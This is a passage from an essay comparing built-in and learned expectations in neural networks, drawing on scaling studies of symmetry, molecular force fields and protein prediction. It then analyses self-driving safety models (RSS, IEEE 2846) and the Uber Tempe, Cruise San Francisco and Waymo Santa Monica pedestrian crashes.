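Over the range tested, the network with built-in structure had about half the error of the standard network. This is a large advantage, because the standard network would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. The advantage stayed roughly constant as compute grew, whereas a simple reading of *The Bitter Lesson* implies that it would shrink.

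The fits don't establish whether the advantage lasts. The two fitted curves meet at about 10^27 operations, but the difference between their exponents is well within the margin of error, so they might meet much earlier or never. Brehmer and colleagues note that the largest language models of the time used about 10^25 operations, a million times more than their largest run. Counting operations also makes the built-in network look better than comparing training times would, because its current software makes poor use of graphics processors. Training times for the same number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten, which could cancel most of the benefit.

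The result was different when the team fixed the compute and varied the number of distinct training scenes. With few scenes, the built-in network was far ahead of the standard one. But the standard network caught up when the training program applied a new random rotation, shift or reflection each time it used a scene, provided that the network went through the data thousands of times. When every scene appeared only once, this augmentation made no difference, and the built-in network remained ahead.

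Augmentation therefore replaced the built-in symmetry where data were scarce, but someone still had to know the symmetry to make the transformed copies. Those copies were designed to teach the symmetry, so augmentation's success does not show that a network would discover it in data not chosen for that purpose.

Both networks had built-in expectations about objects. In each, half of the attention heads combine information only within a single object, and the last step moves each object as a rigid whole, which is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion. In preliminary tests, enforcing rigidity improved the predictions substantially. This suggests that building in these expectations helped both networks on this task, though the study was not designed to measure that.

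### Atoms: a widening gap and a closing one

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it, so this is another task with a known symmetry.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with compute. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and fitted an error curve of the form F/C^γ to each, where C is compute. The last column of the table below is calculated from γ.

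| Network | What it builds in | γ | Fall in error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Symmetry, using simple vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Symmetry, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Symmetry, using more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 60% |

Measuring training time instead of operations gave the same order. Averaging the plain network's predictions over rotated copies lowered its error by a constant factor but did not change γ. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not change γ either.

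This is the best evidence in these comparisons against leaving the network to learn symmetry from data. But the last three networks all have rotational symmetry built in, and their exponents still range from 0.173 to 0.403. Something else must explain that spread, and richer geometric features are a likely explanation. The exponent also rose when the researchers gave eSEN more detailed features without changing its symmetry. So the table shows the value of an architecture designed well for molecules, and symmetry is one part of that design.

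The plain network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because they could not train them stably at scale. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained one on the same large collection of molecules, first to predict energies and forces in coarse steps and then to predict exact values. With a billion parameters, it was about as accurate on some measures as a physics-based network trained with the same compute.

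In the transformer's early layers, the influence of other atoms on each atom's representation fell roughly with the square of the distance, as electrostatic force does, and most of it came from within 6 to 12 ångströms. Designers of physics-based networks often choose a distance limit in that range by hand. The resemblance does not prove that the transformer calculates forces in this way. But in a separate test with invented energy laws, the pattern changed with the law and matched it more closely as the data and the network grew.

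By January 2026, *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reported that networks without built-in rotational symmetry could match the best ones with it in accuracy and speed. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored how exactly networks respect rotation, and found that those with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98 out of 1, while those that had to learn it scored close to 0. Because the score measures exactness, a network with a low score can still make only small errors. But a chemist who needs the symmetry to hold for every molecule cannot rely on good average accuracy.

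In *Screw Attention* (2026), built-in symmetry did not reduce the number of demonstrations a robot controller needed, but it helped when the researchers changed the coordinate frames used to describe the robot. The controllers with the symmetry kept nearly all of their success, while the one without it lost about half on average. That controller had fitted the coordinate convention in its training data, and tests using the same convention would not have revealed this.

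### AlphaFold and image networks

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is the best-known case of designers removing a built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2 had rotational symmetry in its architecture. AlphaFold 3 replaced it with data augmentation, and Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers had found no benefit in keeping it. A leading system can therefore do without the built-in version, but comparing the two systems doesn't show how much the symmetry helped, because AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules and differs in many other ways.

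Replacing architecture with augmentation works only if the network can learn the symmetry from a limited number of transformed copies. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, tested this with a small transformer that classified three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. The transformer needed few copies to learn to ignore shifts and changes of scale, and somewhat more for rotations. Combinations of these were harder to learn, and transformations that distort angles, such as stretching, were the hardest. For the simple transformations, it also handled larger changes than any in its training data, though least well for shifts.

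The reason lies partly in the architecture. A transformer calculates how much one point should influence another by multiplying their coordinates together in a weighted sum, and a simple sum of this kind does not change when both points are rotated. For the points (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sum is 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. After a quarter turn, the points are (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the sum is 0×(−1) + 1×1 = 1. The network still has to learn suitable weights, but a symmetry that suits its basic operation is easier to learn. Even a "plain" transformer is therefore biased toward learning some regularities over others, though nobody designed these biases for data about pedestrians.

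Training data, architecture and size also affect how consistently an image network's internal features follow an object when the image shifts. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) measured this consistency in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* Training on randomly cropped images increased it, and convolutional networks showed more of it than vision transformers. Smaller networks learned more of it than larger ones. The researchers suggest that a small network has to compress what it stores, which favors reusing features. If they are right, adding parameters can weaken this useful regularity even while accuracy improves.

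A preference for shape over texture is a looser expectation than a symmetry. Given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people usually answer "cat", whereas convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs tended to answer "elephant". Researchers could deliberately shift the networks towards shape by training them on pictures with altered textures. Some very large vision transformers later came much closer to people's preference without being trained on such pictures. That fits Sutton's argument, but those transformers also had a different architecture and different training images, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

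### People are not symmetrical

In each of the controlled comparisons, the researchers knew exactly which transformations leave the answer unchanged, so they could build the symmetry in without error or produce any number of transformed examples with correct labels. Nobody has comparable knowledge of pedestrians. Mirroring video is an easy and common form of augmentation, and it is harmless for a rolling dustbin. But people in London usually look right before they cross, because the nearest traffic comes from there, and in mirrored footage they look left first. A vehicle trained on both versions would expect Londoners to check either direction first, and might wrongly infer that a woman looking left has already checked the nearest lane.

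Editing footage to show children who have not noticed the vehicle would be a larger problem. The program can add a van that blocks a child's view, but it also has to change what she does next, and that requires the model of people that the network was supposed to learn. The literature on built-in structure contains little about how to write such a model. Marcus's list of ten candidates for innate machinery includes objects, paths, obstacles and causality, but nothing about other people's minds. He later wrote that inferring intentions perhaps belonged on the list.

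None of the scaling experiments involves people. AGENT compared built-in planning with a learned alternative, but it used only one small training set, so it cannot show whether the difference would shrink with more data. V-JEPA 2 scored poorly on IntPhys 2 after training on more than a million hours of video, which suggests that more data of the same kind will not necessarily close such a gap.

The scaling curves also describe average error, which rare failures barely affect. In the experiment with colliding objects, free flight is easy to predict and collisions are hard. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the network with built-in structure represents free flight and gravity with very little computation, but needs much the same ordinary computation as the standard network to handle collisions precisely. If so, much of the twofold advantage may come from predicting free flight. The published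 curves do not separate free flight from collisions, so they don't show how accurate the predictions are just before contact, when errors matter most for a vehicle near a child.

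## Driving systems: written assumptions and crashes

Developers cannot get enough data on the moments just before a collision by driving alone. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. The three work at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They propose writing down what a vehicle may assume about other road users, then proving that it will not cause a collision as long as those assumptions hold. Driving is unusual because engineers have put some of a machine's expectations about people into numbers, and public agencies investigate when a vehicle hits someone.

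### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's model is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It starts from the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to be reasonably careful but not to prepare for every possibility. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, so no way of driving is absolutely safe. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

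- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way when someone fails to give it.
- Be careful where you cannot see well.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the smallest safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

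- v₁ and v₂, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b, the least it will brake afterwards
- B, the hardest it expects the front car to brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance because that car also moves forward while it stops.

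Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres. If the gap falls below this, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for half a second, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again.

The proof that this prevents collisions works by induction. Every dangerous period begins at a safe distance, and the required response ends it without a collision, so the car is safe at the start of the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a proof-checking program to confirm the result for cars following one another. The same project produced monitors that check whether cars in a simulation satisfy the model's assumptions.

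The guarantee depends on B, which is an expectation about how hard another driver will brake. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 28.5 metres, and a car following 25.7 metres behind might hit it. To rule out such a collision, a designer could assume that any car ahead might stop instantly, which raises the safe distance to about 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to choose the assumed values.

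### Pedestrians in view and out of sight

RSS treats pedestrians much the same way, with different numbers. For a person standing in a residential street, the paper assumes a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. She could move 50 centimetres before stopping, so the vehicle must be able to stay at least that far away from her. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, but the same parameters give only about 5. One advantage of writing an expectation as a formula is that readers can check the arithmetic and find discrepancies like this.

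The model's rules also depend on who has priority. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, but cars have it on some roads with a pavement. On those roads, a vehicle may assume that a person on the pavement will not suddenly run into the road. If she does while the vehicle is still at a safe distance, it must brake. If she steps out when it is closer than that and it hits her, the vehicle is not responsible under RSS.

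As a general rule, the vehicle must assume that any spot it cannot see may contain a road user moving at any possible speed, unless that would create a situation the model classes as unreasonable. One of the paper's examples is a child behind a parked car. Here Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the vehicle to assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in. The rule is therefore consistent with object permanence, since it allows for a child being there, but it lets the delivery vehicle ignore the action that matters most, stepping into its path.

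The values can vary with the place and the conditions, so a regulator could require vehicles to expect running children near a school. The paper proves that no collisions will happen if everyone follows the rules, but this doesn't protect a five-year-old who runs out without looking. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a method related to RSS that has the same limitation. It predicts everywhere other road users could go, except where they alone would be to blame for a crash.

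### IEEE 2846

A company that chooses its own assumptions can choose convenient ones. IEEE, an engineering association, addressed this in 2022 with a standard called IEEE 2846. It lists the minimum assumptions about other people's "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a safety model has to consider in each of a set of driving scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) introduces the idea by asking whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian near the road to jump sideways into it at any moment, or would rely on experience of what pedestrians usually do.

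Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) show how to apply the standard to data. They define a scenario, work out which features of people's movement describe it, decide which of these affect safety, and express each assumption as a bound. For the parked van, one bound might be the highest speed at which a hidden pedestrian could emerge.

A bound of this kind is partly learned and partly built in, because the number comes from recordings but the vehicle then treats it as fixed. Like any estimate from ordinary traffic, it is less reliable for events that rarely appear in the data, such as a child running out from behind a van. Outside a school, such an event may still be easy to foresee, and so count as "foreseeable" despite being rare in the data.

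Engineers still have considerable freedom in choosing the values. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose them, update them as a scene develops and check them against the safety model's behavior. For instance, a vehicle might raise its bound for a hidden pedestrian after a ball rolls out from behind the van. IEEE warns that following this guidance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. An amendment to the standard, which IEEE lists as 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and types of road user.

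### How fast to pass the van

The delivery vehicle needs a speed limit for passing the van. If a child comes into view d metres ahead, the vehicle's stopping distance, vt + v²/2b, must be no more than d. Solving for the highest speed gives

v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

With d = 12 metres, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the limit is √153 − 3, or about 9.4 metres per second (34 km/h). On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared, it falls to 29 km/h. The table gives the dry-road limit for other distances.

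| Distance at which the child appears | Highest speed that allows the vehicle to stop |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h |
| 12 m | 34 km/h |
| 6 m | 22 km/h |
| 3 m | 13 km/h |

The formula is ordinary physics, but the 12 metres is an expectation about the child. If the vehicle keeps to 34 km/h and she steps out when it is six metres away, it hits her at about 30 km/h. As the vehicle approaches the end of the van, the distance at which she might appear shrinks towards zero. If the designer ruled out nothing, the vehicle would have to creep past every parked van. Under the RSS assumption about hidden pedestrians, it would not slow down for her at all.

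A compromise is to assume a top speed for the child and leave more space beside the van. If she runs at 3 metres per second, each extra metre gives the vehicle another third of a second. At 34 km/h, the vehicle travels about three metres in that time. The designer then has to get her top speed right, but does not have to assume she will stay behind the van.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

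The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). With half a second to react, and braking no harder or more abruptly than Uber's limits allowed, the car could have stopped in just over 50 metres. It did not stop in time because the system never predicted her path correctly.

Uber's software gave each object a label, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. Whenever the label changed, the software did not use the earlier positions. It treated anything labeled "other" as stationary.

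| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
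| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The crash involved wrong built-in assumptions about both people and objects. Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that the design did not allow for jaywalking. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

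The rule about earlier positions may therefore have mattered at least as much. Each time the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, though her path was unbroken. The expectation that objects move continuously would have linked those positions, whatever the label. A programmer could have built in this expectation, and Uber later did so.

More driving would not have corrected either rule. Uber's test vehicles had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. A system that learned pedestrians' goals from those trips could at least have learned that people cross between junctions.

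The failure in the last 1.2 seconds was different, because a better expectation would not have prevented it. By then the software predicted a bicycle in the car's path, but the rule for acting on that prediction kept it from braking. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its designers had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, so the system sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

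The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk among the contributing factors. It did not attribute the crash mainly to the software's expectations, although a correct prediction would have given the car time to stop.

After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it allowed for pedestrians crossing between junctions, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation does not show how much each change contributed, because Uber had made several at once.

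A much simpler safeguard might also have saved her. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided hitting her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and because the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to protect pedestrians.

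### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then set off again with her trapped underneath, according to Luu's notes on the report Cruise commissioned from a law firm. It dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

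Cruise also hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that Exponent found the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the first collision. Exponent also concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors the system made after the taxi hit her: it failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's own position. As a result, the taxi kept driving when it should have made an emergency stop.

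The San Francisco taxi seems to have lacked the expectation that a person who was just in front of it, and whom its sensors can no longer locate, is probably still very close and may be underneath it. This expectation is an example of object permanence. In Tempe, explicit rules gave the wrong prediction, while in San Francisco nothing in the system prevented the taxi from moving when the woman's location was unknown.

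A run-time rule could have done this without any model of how a person falls. After contact with a pedestrian, the taxi would stay where it was until the system had located the person or someone had checked. The rule would sometimes leave a taxi blocking a lane unnecessarily, but that is a minor drawback. The rule would work only if the system recognised that the taxi had hit a person, and the system's error about the impact shows that it might not.

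This interpretation is less certain than the one for Tempe, because the system may have contained a suitable expectation that another part of the software overrode. Koopman (2024) notes that the 86-page technical analysis is redacted and that the 109-page legal report is largely about who knew what and who told whom. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, part of the stated reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

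### Santa Monica, 2026

The delivery vehicle's situation occurred in real life on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. The crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child had minor injuries.

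Waymo said its system detected the child and slowed the taxi (The Washington Times, 2026). Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) adds that, in Waymo's view, the taxi performed exactly as planned. The police said the child entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the guard.

Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa*, reports that Waymo gave the taxi's speed as 17 miles per hour (27 km/h). At that speed, a vehicle with the reaction time and braking used for the van needs about 8.6 metres to stop. If the taxi performed similarly, the child probably came into view less than 8.6 metres ahead. To stop within six metres, the taxi would have had to travel at 22 km/h or less.

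Under RSS, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first described it, a vehicle would probably not be responsible for hitting a child who ran out so close to it. But anyone who has seen a school at drop-off time would expect a child to run between parked cars. According to EVMagz, the regulator's investigation covers whether the system was cautious enough given the children, crossing guards and double-parked vehicles.

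The NTSB is also investigating the crash, and in early September 2026 its page still described all aspects as under investigation and gave no probable cause. Until investigators report, it is too early to say whether the system had a wrong expectation or lacked one, or whether the vehicle did as well as it could. The taxi may have been travelling at 27 km/h because its system expected hidden children, or for some unrelated reason.

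### Learned driving with fixed checks

Many of the written assumptions can work alongside a learned driving model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe such a design, in which the vehicle repeats these steps as it drives:

1. The sensing system produces a list of road users, with their positions and speeds.
2. A driving policy, which can come from reinforcement learning, proposes how to steer and how much to accelerate or brake.
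3. For each road user on the list, RSS calculates what limits the vehicle must observe to respond properly.
4. The vehicle obeys the strictest of these limits, even if the policy proposed something else.

The policy can learn to merge smoothly or to leave room for a cyclist, and the limits should rarely take effect. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on RSS, calls RSS a "safety seal" on the vehicle's decisions and extends it to cars with human drivers. The rules do not depend on how the policy makes decisions, so a developer can replace the policy with a larger or newer model and keep the same check.

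The check depends on an accurate list of objects. For much of the time before the Tempe crash, the list contained a stationary object or a vehicle in the next lane. RSS would have given little reason to brake for either, even with a perfect proof. Volvo's emergency braking was a more independent check because it had its own radar and camera. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's system on and worked with Volvo to decide which system would have priority if both tried to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise want each object to be detectable by at least two independent sensing systems.

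Extra sensors cannot detect a child if the van hides her from all of them. The check then has to add a possible child to the list, and the designer again has to decide how fast she might come out.

Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests that even a simple rule can be hard to apply in a deployed vehicle. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo driverless vehicles continues following latest collision with student* reports that Waymo's vehicles kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after several attempts to fix the problem. The vehicles may have failed to recognise when the rule applied, or the rule may have conflicted with something else in the software. Each problem would need a different repair, and an outsider who sees only the violations cannot tell which one occurred.

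### The limits of crash reports

Three crashes are too few to compare built-in expectations with learned ones. They are also a biased sample, because investigators don't write reports when a fixed rule makes a vehicle slow down and a child crosses safely, or when a learned model correctly predicts that a child will step into the road.

A developer's earlier crashes may also give no warning of a flaw in its software. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, and in the other four, the test vehicle did not hit a pedestrian. An engineer could have studied all 37 without finding any sign that the software failed to allow for jaywalking.

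There is also no control group, because no one drove the same road in Tempe with a learned predictor in place of Uber's rules. Uber and Volvo ran the simulations that come closest, each testing its own system. Much of the systems' design remains private, especially in the Cruise case.

Crash reports may also make hand-written assumptions look worse than learned ones, because investigators can identify a faulty rule. The NTSB could describe what Uber's software did each time a label changed, and Uber could rewrite that part. If a neural network had learned the same behavior from its training data, the report might have recorded only that the system failed to predict the woman's path.
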